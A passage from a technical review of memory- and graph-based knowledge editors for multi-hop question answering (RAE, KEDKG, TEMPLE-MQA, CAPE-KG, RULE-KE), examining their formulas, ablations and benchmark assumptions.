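The probability of a whole question is far below 0.37. If a question had 20 words and each had a one-in-five chance of coming next, its probability would be about $10^{-14}$. Suppose the right path raises this to $10^{-12}$ and an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged. Then $p \log p$ is about $-3 \times 10^{-11}$ for the right path and $-3 \times 10^{-13}$ for the irrelevant one. The irrelevant path has the higher value, so a search that followed the formula literally would select paths that make the question less likely.

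The mistake comes from keeping only one term of the entropy sum. A single term doesn't reflect that raising the probability of one question lowers the probability of others, or that the total entropy falls once one question dominates.

A small change repairs the argument. Mutual information is also the average, over all pairs of questions and paths, of

$$
\log \frac{p(q \mid G)}{p(q)} = \log \frac{p(G \mid q)}{p(G)}.
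$$

This quantity, known as pointwise mutual information, measures how strongly a question and a path are associated. It always rises with the ratio, so information theory justifies ranking paths by the ratio without the $p \log p$ step. RAE's experiments almost certainly used a score that rises with the ratio, because a search for the least relevant paths would be very unlikely to find the right chain as often as RAE did.

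### What the theorem assumes

Shi and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why a path that shares information with the question should help the model answer. It relies on a theory of in-context learning in which a language model infers a hidden concept $\theta$ from its prompt, roughly what the question is really about. The theorem gives a lower bound on how informative the retrieved path is about this concept:

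$$
I(G;\theta) \ge I(G;q).
$$

If the bound holds, a path that is more informative about the question guarantees a minimum of information about the concept. The proof assumes a Markov chain $G \to \theta \to q$, which means that once the concept is fixed, the path and the wording of the question have nothing more to do with each other. One can expand the information that the path carries about the question and the concept together in two ways:

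$$
I(G;\theta) + I(G;q \mid \theta) = I(G;q) + I(G;\theta \mid q).
$$

Under the Markov assumption, the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the bound follows. The two sides are equal only if $I(G;\theta \mid q) = 0$, that is, if the path adds no information about the concept beyond what the question provides. The paper's proof gives a different condition for equality, which is wrong but doesn't affect the bound.

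The Markov assumption is harder to accept. RAE chooses its path by feeding the question's words to a language model, so two phrasings of the same question can lead to different paths. In an extreme case, the path might depend only on the phrasing and not on the concept. Then $I(G;q)$ would be positive and $I(G;\theta)$ would be zero, and the bound would fail. Even where the bound holds, it concerns information and doesn't show that RAE's answers are correct, so RAE has to be judged by its results.

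### Removing surplus facts

The search runs for a set number of steps, even if it finds the answer earlier. On the Misery question, it might continue from Birmingham to the United Kingdom through "country", and from there to Europe through "continent". These facts are true of the edited graph but irrelevant to the question, and they could mislead the model that writes the answer.

RAE's pruning step compares the beginnings of the path, called its prefixes: the first fact alone, the first two, and so on. It adds each prefix to the prompt in turn and measures the entropy of the model's output,

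$$
H = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log p(y),
$$

where $y$ ranges over possible outputs. It keeps the prefix with the lowest entropy, the one that makes the model most certain. The next table shows how this should work for the Misery question, again with invented probabilities.

| Facts kept | Probable answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First fact only | London 60%, Nairobi 40% | 0.67 |
| First three facts | Birmingham 95%, London 5% | 0.20 |
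| All five facts | Birmingham 80%, London 20% | 0.50 |

The model has to guess if it has too few facts, and extra facts distract it. The first three facts give the lowest entropy, so RAE keeps them and answers Birmingham.

In the experiments, pruning raised accuracy by 8.3 points on average. The CIKM version reports this as a relative gain of 14.5%, which would match an average accuracy of about 57% without pruning. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) compares several editors, including RAE, and tests the effect of irrelevant facts by adding up to two for each fact that a question needs. A four-hop question can therefore come with eight irrelevant facts. RAE's own search produces only two when it follows the right chain, because of how Shi and colleagues set the search depth.

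Pruning can fail when the model gives a wrong answer high probability, which is a particular risk with indirect edits. A model trained on text saying that Dawkins is British and London is the British capital may need only the first of the three retrieved facts to give London a 98% probability. The entropy would then be about 0.10, lower than the 0.20 for the correct three facts. RAE would discard the capital edit it had retrieved and give the same wrong answer as a similarity search that had missed the edit. Deliberately false edits make this more likely, since a fact that contradicts the model's training can raise the entropy. The average gain shows that pruning helps more often than it harms, but it could still reduce accuracy on questions like this one.

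Pruning also can only remove facts from the end of the path. If the search picks a wrong fact at the second hop and the rest of the path follows from it, no prefix contains the right chain. RAE can at most keep the first fact and leave the model to complete the chain from memory. Pruning therefore determines, after the search, how much of the chain comes from the graph and how much from the model.

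### How often the search finds the right chain

Shi and colleagues measured how often different methods retrieved the exact chain of facts for a question. On four-hop questions, RAE with GPT-J retrieved it in 54.0% of cases, and MeLLo's method of splitting the question did so in 25.7%. A third method, which followed the graph's edges as RAE does but chose each edge by embedding similarity, retrieved it in 0.0%.

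The last result is the most informative about the value of a graph because, like KEDKG's ablation, it suggests that a graph helps little without a reliable way to choose among its edges. RAE shows that a language model can make this choice without training on the benchmark's relations, though doing so requires many more probability estimates.

MeLLo found the right facts for 80.0% of two-hop questions, more than RAE did with any of the language models tested. Short questions are easy to split, and the resulting sub-questions resemble the stored facts closely enough for a similarity search. If each hop succeeded independently, 80.0% on two hops would mean that about 89% of hops succeed, and MeLLo would complete 64% of four-hop chains. It actually completed 25.7%, or about 71% per hop, so longer questions make each split less reliable as well as adding more chances to fail. RAE completed 54.0%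 of four-hop chains, or about 86% per hop. It seems better suited to long chains, while decomposition is simpler and more accurate for short ones.

The figures first appeared in the preprint. The CIKM version relabels them as precision at $K$, which usually means the share of the first $K$ retrieved items that are relevant. That label can't be right, because one method has 14.0% for the first fact and 0.0% for the first four. If the first fact is right in 14% of cases, at least 3.5% of the first four facts must be right on average. The figures make sense only if every fact up to that point has to be correct, as in an exact chain.

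### Accuracy of the final answers

With Llama 2 as the language model and all edits stored, RAE answered 69.1% of the MQuAKE-CF questions correctly, compared with 20.7% for MeLLo. The preprint and the CIKM version report the same figures. Errors in the benchmark's reference answers affect both figures, as they do every score on MQuAKE. RAE's accuracy with GPT-J and Vicuna was within about two points of its accuracy with Llama 2, whereas PokeMQA's accuracy depends heavily on the model.

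The CIKM version adds a comparison that helps separate the effect of the graph from that of RAE's scoring. Subgraph Retriever, from earlier work on question answering, searches the same edited graph but doesn't divide by the probability the path would have without the question. It scored 45.7% with Llama 2.

| Method, with Llama 2 | Uses the edited graph | Divides by the probability without the question | Accuracy, per cent |
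|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | no | no | 20.7 |
| Subgraph Retriever | yes | no | 45.7 |
| RAE | yes | yes | 69.1 |

Subgraph Retriever leads MeLLo by 25.0 points, and RAE leads Subgraph Retriever by 23.4. The first gap can't be credited to the graph alone, or the second to the division alone, because the methods differ in other ways too. Small models perform poorly with MeLLo's prompt, so a stronger model would probably close part of the first gap. The second gap includes the effect of any other differences in how the two methods score edges, and pruning may account for some of it. Testing RAE with only the division removed would measure the division's effect more cleanly. Still, the second gap is large even though RAE and Subgraph Retriever had the same facts available, so which edge an editor chooses matters about as much here as whether it has a graph.

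Like RAE, GMeLLo uses a merged graph. With GPT-J and the full memory, RAE scored about 20 points higher than GMeLLo, but the scores come from separate papers, so the exact gap means little. One likely cause is that a single wrong relation can leave GMeLLo's query with no result. RAE chooses only from edges that exist, so it always has an edge to follow, and it can use the edges at each node to help interpret the question.

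### What the test made easier

According to the appendix of the CIKM version, Shi and colleagues set the search depth to two more than the number of hops in the benchmark's own chain, so it was four for two-hop questions, five for three-hop questions and six for four-hop questions. A user who asks about the author of Misery wouldn't know how many hops the answer needs.

Knowing the number of hops limits how many surplus facts pruning has to remove and reduces their influence on the choice between the two final paths. RAE scores the whole path, including any steps after the answer, so a correct chain followed by two steps barely related to the question could score lower than a wrong chain whose last steps fit the question better. If RAE used a depth of six for every question, a two-hop chain would have four surplus steps instead of two. Pruning might still remove them, but the published scores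 come from an easier setting. Running every question at the same depth would be a simple way to test how much knowing the number of hops contributed.

The assumption that the starting entity is known also suits *MQuAKE*, because each of its questions asks about a single head entity. In ordinary use, an editor would have to find the starting entity, and a question that compares two novels' authors has two starting entities. An editor could search from each novel and compare the results, but it would first have to detect that the question has two parts, which brings back some of the decomposition that RAE avoids.

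The assumption that each relation has one object is safe for an edited author or capital, but it is false for much of Wikidata. Stephen King, for example, has three children. In a question about one of them, RAE's formula would give all three "child" edges the same score, because it scores the relation and not the object. If the search treated them as separate paths, two of them could fill the beam, crowding out the third child and every other relation. Scoring the objects with the language model too could help when a question asks about, say, a child who writes horror fiction. But this would require more estimates, and the scores would depend on the old knowledge that an edit is supposed to override. A model that has not learned to associate Richard Dawkins with Misery would give him a very low probability as its author. Treating the object as certain prevents that low probability from counting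 against the edit.

The graph must also contain the unedited facts. Liu and colleagues left RAE out of their comparison of editors because it relies on a complete external knowledge base. Their objection is fair for companies and subjects that Wikidata covers poorly. RAE's search also makes gaps hard to notice. If Dawkins's citizenship were missing, GMeLLo's query would return nothing, but RAE would follow the next best edge from his node, perhaps "place of birth" to Nairobi, and then continue to Kenya and its capital. If pruning then cut the path back to the Misery edit, the model would supply the missing citizenship from memory. It would probably answer London, since RAE doesn't go back to the graph to check for an edit to the British capital.

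## Conflicting edits: overwriting, dating and separate layers

RAE's search assumes that each subject-relation pair has a single object. A memory that keeps receiving edits will eventually contain two objects for the same pair, and the editor then has to choose between them.

Edits often conflict because the fact has changed again. Lu and colleagues call this secondary editing and use the next host of the Olympic Games as an example. A model trained when the answer was Tokyo needs an edit to Paris, and after the Paris Games it needs another to Los Angeles. A flat memory that only adds sentences will then contain one naming Paris as the next host and another naming Los Angeles. Both are about equally similar to any question about the next Games, so a similarity search can't identify the current one.

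Sometimes both edits are true. For example, a person can sometimes gain a second citizenship without losing the first. Edits can also come from people who want different things. Deng and colleagues give an example in which one edit places the origin of K-pop in Turkey and another places it in Germany. These edits belong to different test cases, but they could equally belong to two novelists who share a model and have each invented a different history for the genre.

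### Overwriting the earlier edit

KEDKG keeps the newest edit and deletes any earlier one with the same subject and relation. This works for the Olympic host, because the graph then has a single edge to Los Angeles. A system that stores edits as a flat memory of sentences would first have to detect that two differently worded sentences concern the same fact before it could delete the older one.

Lu and colleagues tested the rule by removing it. The table shows the results on MQuAKE-CF-3K with Llama 2-7B, in per cent.

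| Cases in memory | M-Acc with the rule | M-Acc without it | H-Acc with the rule | H-Acc without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.80 | 66.30 | 63.67 | 63.43 |
| 100 | 58.50 | 58.43 | 55.37 | 54.60 |
| 3,000 | 48.30 | 41.10 | 43.90 | 36.83 |

Removing the rule has almost no effect until the memory is full, when it lowers both measures by about seven points. Lu and colleagues explain that conflicting edits are rare in small batches but disrupt retrieval in large ones.

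However, this isn't quite a test of secondary editing, because the edits in MQuAKE-CF-3K have no order in time. If one case requires K-pop to come from Turkey and another requires it to come from Germany, a single edge can satisfy only one of them. The rule may still help by making the choice consistent. Suppose a chain depends on two contested facts, each with two stored objects. Choosing at random would get both right a quarter of the time, while keeping the newest edits would get both right whenever the chain's own edits arrived last. Lu and colleagues don't describe how KEDKG chooses between two edges with the same label when the rule is off, so it is unclear how much this consistency contributes.

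The results on MQuAKE-T are also slightly odd. Lu and colleagues state that this dataset has no conflicting edits. With all the edits in memory, removing the rule left M-Acc at 71.15% but lowered H-Acc from 66.76% to 63.81%. If nothing in the graph conflicted, the rule would have had nothing to delete. One possible cause is the extra triples that REBEL adds, which can conflict even when the edits themselves don't.

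The rule causes problems when a relation can have several objects. Suppose Richard Dawkins acquired Irish citizenship and kept his British one, and KEDKG received a sentence about each.

| Sentence received | His citizenship in the graph afterwards |
|---|---|
| Richard Dawkins is a citizen of the United Kingdom. | United Kingdom |
| Richard Dawkins is a citizen of Ireland. | Ireland |

The second sentence causes KEDKG to delete a fact that is still true. KEDKG now answers the Misery question with Dublin and never reaches the edit that made Birmingham the British capital. If asked about the monarch of the author's country, it would look for a monarch of Ireland, which has none.

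KEDKG would make the same mistake if it had received only the second sentence. Its graph would then have no British edge to delete, but the gate would accept the Irish edge as the answer to any question about Dawkins's citizenship. The language model, which could probably have answered that he is British, would not be used for that hop.

To avoid this, an editor has to establish whether a new fact replaces the old one or adds to it. A list of relations that allow only one object would help, though it would need exceptions, such as for South Africa, which has three capitals. The list also wouldn't help when someone gives up one citizenship for another, because a person can hold several citizenships but the old edge should still be deleted in this case. An edit written in full, as (Richard Dawkins, country of citizenship, United Kingdom → Ireland), would identify the edge to delete. But KEDKG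 receives only a sentence with the new object, and that sentence is the same whether or not Dawkins gave up his British citizenship.

### Dating both facts

Overwriting also removes facts that used to be true. Once Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson in the graph, the graph no longer records who was British prime minister in 2020. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes an editor called TEMPLE-MQA that keeps both facts and records when each was true. A dated fact has the form $(s, r, o, \tau_s, \tau_e)$, where $\tau_s$ and $\tau_e$ are the start and end of the period.

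TEMPLE-MQA works as follows:

1. A language model turns each sentence into a dated fact and adds the type of the object, such as person or city. A sentence about Donald Trump's marriage to Marla Maples becomes (Donald Trump, spouse, Marla Maples, 1993, 1999), with the type "person".
2. The editor stores the fact under every name that Wikidata lists for the subject.
3. When a question arrives, the language model writes the whole path of relations and types in one step, along with the period the question asks about. For "Who was the owner of Tom's company from 2018 to 2020?", the path goes from Tom to a company and then to its owner, and the period is 2018 to 2020.
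4. At each hop, the editor takes the edges that leave the current entity and discards those whose dates don't fit the period.
5. It ranks the remaining edges by how similar their relation and object type are to those in the path. If the best score is above a threshold, that edge's object is the answer to the hop. Otherwise, the language model answers from its own knowledge, with the period in its prompt.

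The type helps resolve ambiguous names such as "Washington", which can be a city or a person. Writing the path in one step also saves time. On four-hop questions, TEMPLE-MQA took 7.0 seconds on average, compared with 16.4 for MeLLo and 18.9 for PokeMQA.

For a question about the period from $\tau_s^Q$ to $\tau_e^Q$, the date filter keeps a fact if

$$
\tau_s \ge \tau_s^Q \quad \text{and} \quad \tau_e \le \tau_e^Q .
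$$

The fact's period must therefore lie entirely within the question's period. The next table applies this condition to British prime ministers, with dates given as years.

| Stored fact | Question about 2019 to 2022 | Question about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Theresa May, 2016–2019 | discarded | discarded |
| Boris Johnson, 2019–2022 | kept | discarded |
| Liz Truss, 2022–2022 | kept | discarded |
| Rishi Sunak, 2022–2024 | discarded | discarded |

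Taken literally, the formula discards Johnson when the question is about 2020, although he was prime minister all that year. The editor would then rely on the model's memory. Checking whether the two periods overlap would fix this. For the longer period, the filter keeps both Johnson and Truss, and the ranking can't separate them because their edges have the same relation and type. Exact dates would help only if the question were as exact as the dates.

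The historical questions that Cheng and colleagues wrote for their benchmark, TKEMQA, avoid the first problem. Their example is who headed Taiwan's government from 2019 to 2023, and the stored fact has the same two years, so the editor only has to match them. Users are more likely to ask about a single year or give no year.

TKEMQA has 2,000 questions of one to four hops. Each depends on one fact that changed after 2022, and 1,166 also depend on an invented edit without a date. One example asks which continent contains the country where Taiwan's head of government after 2023 holds citizenship. The dated fact is that Chen Chien-jen is the head of government, and an invented edit makes him a citizen of Algeria, so the answer is Africa.

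A second version, TKEMQA-HK, adds two older facts to memory for each case, such as the previous heads of Taiwan's government. Comparing the two versions shows how much these older facts interfere with questions about the present. The scores are M-Acc percentages with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

| Editor | 1 case, without older facts | 1 case, with older facts | All cases, without older facts | All cases, with older facts |
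|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 82.14 | 56.04 | 47.53 | 31.45 |
| PokeMQA | 70.18 | 50.27 | 43.80 | 27.42 |
| TEMPLE-MQA | 85.53 | 85.51 | 80.50 | 80.09 |

This is strong evidence for storing dates. With one case in memory there are only a few facts to search, yet adding two older ones lowers MeLLo's score by 26 points and PokeMQA's by 20. TEMPLE-MQA's score barely drops because it stores dates. A flat list with dates could work too, as long as the editor filtered by date before searching by similarity.

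Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on AToKe, an earlier benchmark of single-hop questions about dated facts. One part of AToKe tests repeated edits directly by changing each fact twice. With all edits in memory and GPT-J as the language model, TEMPLE-MQA correctly answered 96.5% of questions about current facts and 96.4% of questions about earlier facts. PokeMQA scored 72.7% and 41.0%. The weight editor ROME, which handled only one case at a time, scored 98.9% on current facts but 0.4% on earlier ones.

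Dates in the graph help with past facts only if those facts are stored. On the version of TKEMQA without the older facts, with all edits in memory, TEMPLE-MQA correctly answered 33.1% of the historical questions and MeLLo 36.6%. Cheng and colleagues credit MeLLo's lead to its contradiction check, which can reject an edit that doesn't apply.

Each question must also state its period explicitly. Cheng and colleagues didn't test questions with relative or implied dates, such as one about the prime minister during the London Olympics, because TEMPLE-MQA can't handle them. TEMPLE-MQA applies a single period to the whole chain, but a question such as "Where does the prime minister of 2010 live now?" needs one period for the office and another for the home.

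Most edits in this literature have no dates. On MQuAKE, TEMPLE-MQA stores only the new facts, and its date filter has no effect. With GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, its M-Acc on MQuAKE-CF-3K fell from 78.11% with one case in memory to 53.68% with all 3,000. The most useful part of its retrieval in this setting was restricting the search to edges that start at the right subject. Removing this restriction lowered M-Acc to 44.09% with the full memory but barely changed it with one case. The published ranking formula compares only relations and types, so hundreds of edits about different countries' capitals would have nearly the same score, and removing the restriction would be expected to lower accuracy more than it did. The version without the restriction may have used the subject in some other way.

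### A separate layer for each case

Cheng and colleagues attribute much of TEMPLE-MQA's decline on MQuAKE to conflicts between test cases. In one case, an edit makes Peter Green a citizen of Nigeria, and the question is which continent his country is on. The expected answer is Africa, but an edit from another case moves Nigeria to North America. With both edits in memory, an editor that follows the chain correctly will answer "North America", which counts as wrong.

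The two edits belong to different imaginary worlds, and neither KEDKG's rule nor dates can resolve the conflict between them. KEDKG's rule has no earlier edit to overwrite, because only one edit concerns Nigeria's continent, and neither edit has a date.

CAPE-KG, the editor by Deng and colleagues, keeps such worlds apart. It has a base graph $B$ that contains only unedited facts. For each test case $c$, it also has an overlay $O_c$, a small layer with that case's edits. If the overlay has an object for a subject and relation, CAPE-KG uses that object. Otherwise it uses the one in the base graph:

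$$
o_c(s,r) = \begin{cases} O_c(s,r) & \text{if the overlay has an edit for } (s,r), \\ B(s,r) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

An edit never changes the base graph or another case's overlay. K-pop can originate in Turkey in one overlay and in Germany in another. For the Peter Green question, the overlay contains his new Nigerian citizenship and the base graph contains Nigeria's continent, so the answer is Africa.

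CAPE-KG first splits the question into sub-questions, then decides which layer should answer each one. Let $S_c$ be the set of subjects in the case's edits and $R_c$ the set of relations. A sub-question $q_i$ with subject $s_i$ and relation $r_i$ goes to

$$
L(q_i) = \begin{cases} \text{the overlay } O_c & \text{if } s_i \in S_c \text{ or } r_i \in R_c, \\ \text{the base graph } B & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
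$$

For the Misery question, $S_c$ contains Misery and the United Kingdom, and $R_c$ contains "author" and "capital". The first and last sub-questions go to the overlay, and the one about Dawkins's citizenship goes to the base graph. Because a match in either set is enough, a sub-question about the capital of France would also go to the overlay. The lookup should then find no edit for France and return to the base graph. Deng and colleagues accept these unnecessary lookups to miss fewer edits.

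CAPE-KG then looks for the sub-question's subject in up to three stages:

1. **High confidence.** KEDKG's entity detector scores each candidate name. CAPE-KG keeps those with a score of at least 0.6, removes any that are more than one standard deviation below the mean, and tries the rest in order. It lowers the scores of edited entities that the sub-question doesn't mention.
2. **Low confidence.** If no candidate reaches 0.6, a language model picks the most plausible one from the original list.
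3. **Failure.** If this still produces no valid entity, a relation detector checks whether the sub-question falls within the scope of an edit. If it does, the language model receives the whole edited triple in its prompt. If not, it answers from its own knowledge.

For example, if three candidates scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.62, the mean would be about 0.82 and the standard deviation about 0.15. The first stage would discard the third candidate, although its score is above 0.6. The failure stage matters most for indirect edits, because it may let CAPE-KG supply an edit where KEDKG would fall back to the old answer.

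### Why CAPE-KG's accuracy doesn't fall

CAPE-KG's scores hardly change as the memory grows. With Llama 2-7B on MQuAKE-CF-3K, its M-Acc was 78.03% with one case in memory, 78.93% with 100 and 78.38% with all 3,000. KEDKG lost 18.5 points over the same range. Across both datasets and all three language models, Deng and colleagues report an average gap of 0.65 points between the smallest and largest settings, which they attribute to the isolated overlays.

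A simpler explanation is that storing more cases doesn't make the question harder. Every symbol in the routing rule depends on $c$, the case the question belongs to, and the paper describes no step in which CAPE-KG works out $c$ from the question. In the test, each question comes with its own case, so the editor appears to be given the overlay to use. It searches one overlay with at most four edits whether one case is stored or 3,000, and the other overlays can't affect the answer.

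The routing rule and the failure stage also depend on small overlays. MQuAKE's chains use only 37 relations, so if one overlay held thousands of edits, $R_c$ would contain nearly all of them and nearly every sub-question would go to the overlay. In the failure stage, a sub-question about a capital can match only one or two triples in an overlay with two edits, even if the editor hasn't identified the country. With thousands of edits, it could match dozens.

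The ablation supports this reading. Deng and colleagues ran CAPE-KG on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct with one module disabled at a time. The table gives M-Acc on MQuAKE-CF-3K in per cent, with KEDKG's scores for comparison.

| Editor | 1 case in memory | 3,000 cases in memory |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE-KG, complete | 79.78 | 79.03 |
| Without the layered graph | 75.00 | 75.67 |
| Without the update module | 77.40 | 74.29 |
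| Without the retrieval module | 53.33 | 51.93 |
| KEDKG | 68.00 | 49.10 |

With the full memory, removing the retrieval module lowers CAPE-KG's score by 27.1 points, while removing the layered graph lowers it by 3.4. Deng and colleagues suggest that the graph and update modules matter less because their effect depends on how many conflicts the dataset contains. But KEDKG loses 19 points on the same data as the memory fills. If the layers protected CAPE-KG from that loss, the version without them should have suffered much of it. Instead, that version scored slightly higher with 3,000 cases than with one. No version lost more than about three points as the memory filled, so something that none of the ablations removed must have kept the cases apart, most likely the way the test assigns edits to questions.

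CAPE-KG also leads KEDKG by 11 points when memory holds only one case and the model is Llama 2-7B. Isolation can't explain this lead, because with one case there are no edits from other cases to isolate. CAPE-KG's extra retrieval stages probably account for much of it. Its base graph may also help, since KEDKG relies on the language model for every unedited fact. With the full memory, the lead grows to 30 points, almost entirely because KEDKG's score falls.

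Deng and colleagues state their assumption openly. They write that isolating cases matches how the benchmark is scored and reflects practical situations in which separate users or domains need edits that don't affect one another. This defence is reasonable. A company that serves many customers with one model shouldn't let one customer's corrections change another's answers, and each customer's account would identify the right overlay, so $c$ would be available to the system.

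MQuAKE's cases don't represent users well, though. A user might store hundreds or thousands of edits in one overlay. Within an overlay, CAPE-KG gives precedence to the current edit for each subject and relation, much as KEDKG does, so a second citizenship could again replace the first. A more realistic test would divide the 3,000 cases among, say, 30 simulated users, avoid contradictions within each user's share, and give the editor only the user's identity. The editor would then have to find the right edits among those from 100 cases.

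Without a user's identity, the system would have to choose the overlay from the question, which could bring back the indirect-dependence failure. In KEDKG's football example, the question names only Watford F.C., while the edits concern association football and Brazil. The overlay containing these edits shares no entity with the question, so a similarity search over overlays could easily pick the wrong one. The editor would have to work out part of the chain before it could tell which overlay to use.

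A deployed system would also need to put each edit in the right layer. The name of a new prime minister should go in the base graph, where it can be used to answer everyone's questions, while a novelist's invented history of K-pop belongs in a private overlay. The system can't tell which layer is right from the text of an edit alone, so the person who submits it or an administrator would have to decide. Private edits could also become outdated. If a customer had corrected the name of the prime minister in 2023, that edit would hide every later change of prime minister in the base graph until someone removed it. Dating the facts in both layers would at least let the system detect that the base graph had the newer one.

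## Consequences of an edit that lie on no stored path

Overwriting, dates and separate layers settle conflicts between facts with the same subject and relation. An edit can also make facts with other subjects or relations outdated. For example, an edit that changes a person's spouse also changes who the new spouse is married to, and an edit that changes a person's mother also changes their siblings. An editor that only follows stored edges misses these changes unless it has first derived them from the edit and stored them.

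### A new mother and an old sibling

Suppose Anna and Ben are siblings because Ruth is the mother of both, and they share no other parent. An edit changes Anna's mother to Clara, whose son David is a pilot. Ben is a teacher. The question is what Anna's sibling does for a living, and the answer should change from teacher to pilot. After the edit, a merged graph contains these triples:

| Triple | Status after the edit |
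|---|---|
| (Anna, mother, Clara) | new |
| (Clara, child, David) | still true |
| (David, occupation, pilot) | still true |
| (Anna, sibling, Ben) | outdated, but still stored |
| (Ben, occupation, teacher) | still true |

GMeLLo would translate the question into the relations "sibling" and "occupation", follow the old edge to Ben and answer "teacher". RAE would probably do the same, because "sibling" fits the question better than any other edge at Anna's node. KEDKG stores only the edit in its graph. Its relation detector should reject the "mother" edge for a question about a sibling, and the language model would then answer from memory, where Ben is still Anna's brother.

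If the base graph had no sibling edge for Anna, GMeLLo's query would return nothing, but RAE might go from Anna to Clara to David and get the right answer. A missing sibling edge could therefore do less harm here than an outdated one. The path through Clara exists with or without the sibling edge. To prefer that path to a stored sibling edge, an editor needs the rule that a mother's other children are one's siblings, and it has to detect that the edit has made the stored edge outdated.

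### The RippleEdits categories

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such changes the ripple effect of an edit. For an edit $\delta$, the ripple effect $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ is the set of triples that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The edit's severity is the number of triples in this set. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit, because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome.

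The RippleEdits benchmark tests facts within two hops of the edit's subject or object. The table illustrates its six categories with an example from the paper, an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Category | What should hold after the edit | What the editor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality I | Carminowe's profession is now a profession of Prince's siblings | a chain of stored triples |
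| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Carminowe as a sibling | a chain of stored triples |
| Logical generalization | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling | a rule |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling | an alias |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | a decision to keep the other objects |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | a decision to leave other relations alone |

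MQuAKE tests only the two kinds of compositionality. The aliases on KEDKG's nodes help with subject aliasing. GMeLLo's update would fail the preservation test because it deletes every existing sibling edge before adding the one to Carminowe. Relation specificity is easy for an editor that changes one edge at a time, but harder for one that also applies rules, because each rule is meant to change another relation.

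Cohen and colleagues tested three weight editors and a baseline that puts the edit in the prompt. The baseline shows what a memory-based editor could achieve if it always retrieved the right edit. With GPT-3 and edits about popular entities, it scored 86.1% on Compositionality I and 65.6% on Compositionality II, but only 31.0% on logical generalization. For recently added facts, the three scores were 100%, 91.3% and 33.3%, so the model missed many logical consequences of an edit even when the edit was in the prompt.

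GPT-3's score is low partly because it often declined to answer. In a sample of 100 logical generalization queries, it declined 49%, compared with 28% for the much smaller LLaMA, which scored 57.2% on the popular edits. These scores are only roughly comparable between models, because each covers only the edits that the model took up successfully. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes the same problem in its own RippleEdits results, where the number of edits behind a score ranged from 18 to 99. Weight editors were still weak at logical generalization in 2025, when *SUIT* reported scores of 19% to 26% for three of them on 100 popular edits.

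It isn't always clear which facts an edit should change. In the example, Prince's mother stays the same when he gains a sibling. But under one of the rules Cohen and colleagues wrote for the benchmark, siblings have the same mother, so Carminowe's mother would become Prince's mother too. One could equally keep Prince's mother and change Carminowe's. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same ambiguity with fathers. An edit that makes A and B siblings doesn't specify whether A joined B's family or B joined A's. Their system stores both possibilities as templates, so that a user or another program can choose.

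### How RULE-KE derives new edits

*Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Ali and colleagues, 2024) proposes RULE-KE, which derives the facts that follow from an edit before any question arrives. RULE-KE adds these facts to the memory of an existing editor, which then answers questions as usual.

Each rule has the form

$$
r_1(z_0, z_1) \wedge r_2(z_1, z_2) \wedge \dots \wedge r_n(z_{n-1}, z_n) \rightarrow r_h(z_0, z_n),
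$$

where the relations on the left are the rule's conditions and $r_h$ is the relation it concludes. For example, if Tom's father is John and John's wife is Amy, then Tom's mother is Amy. RULE-KE works in four steps:

1. **Mining.** A program called AMIE-3 searches Wikidata for relations that regularly occur together and turns them into rules. Each rule gets a score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true.
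2. **Triggering.** When an edit arrives, RULE-KE compares the embedding of its relation with those of each rule's conditions. It multiplies the highest similarity by $\alpha$ and applies the rule if the result is above 0.8.
3. **Filling in the chain.** The edit supplies two neighbouring entities in the rule. RULE-KE finds the rest by working forward to $z_n$ and backward to $z_0$. At each step it looks for a matching edit in memory, and if there is none, it prompts a language model for the missing entity.
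4. **Storing.** RULE-KE writes the conclusion into memory as an edit with an empty old object, (subject, relation, null → new object).

In one of the paper's examples, an edit makes Albert Einstein the American head of state, and the question is who the First Lady's father is. The edit triggers the rule that a head of state's wife is the First Lady. No edit concerns Einstein's wife, so the language model supplies Elsa Einstein, and RULE-KE stores her as the First Lady. The editor can now answer "Who is the First Lady of America?" from memory and go on to her father, Rudolf Einstein. This also remedies edit skipping, because the sub-question that skips the president can now match a stored edit.

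The triggering step combines uncertainty about whether a rule is true and whether it concerns this relation into one number. To fire, a rule with a score of 0.95 needs a similarity above about 0.84, and one with a score of 0.85 needs about 0.94. Rules that score 0.8 or less never fire. Once a rule has fired, however, RULE-KE no longer accounts for this uncertainty, and it stores the conclusion of a rule that scored 0.85 in the same form as an edit that a person has entered.

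The rules also cannot derive the reverse of a triple, such as (B, spouse, A) from (A, spouse, B), because their conclusions always run in the same direction as the chain. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that edits a graph and a model's weights together. The system looks up whether a relation is reversible and, if so, stores the triple in both directions. KEDKG also stores some reverse triples, but only when its extractor happens to produce them.

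### Gains on MQuAKE and RKE-EVAL

MQuAKE's questions name each relation in a chain, so answering them seldom requires a rule. Cheng and colleagues therefore built RKE-EVAL, a set of 2,947 questions with two to four hops. They took chains of facts from Wikidata, changed some of the facts, and used one of 17 rules to merge two neighbouring relations into one. For example, a question about the company of Tom's father's wife becomes one about the company of Tom's mother, so it no longer mentions the father, even though the edit may be about him.

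They added RULE-KE to three memory-based editors. The table gives multi-hop accuracy in per cent with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, before and after the addition.

| Editor | MQuAKE-CF-3K, 1 case | MQuAKE-CF-3K, all cases | RKE-EVAL, 1 case | RKE-EVAL, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 59.67 → 69.33 | 35.81 → 42.06 | 29.05 → 62.51 | 10.14 → 32.43 |
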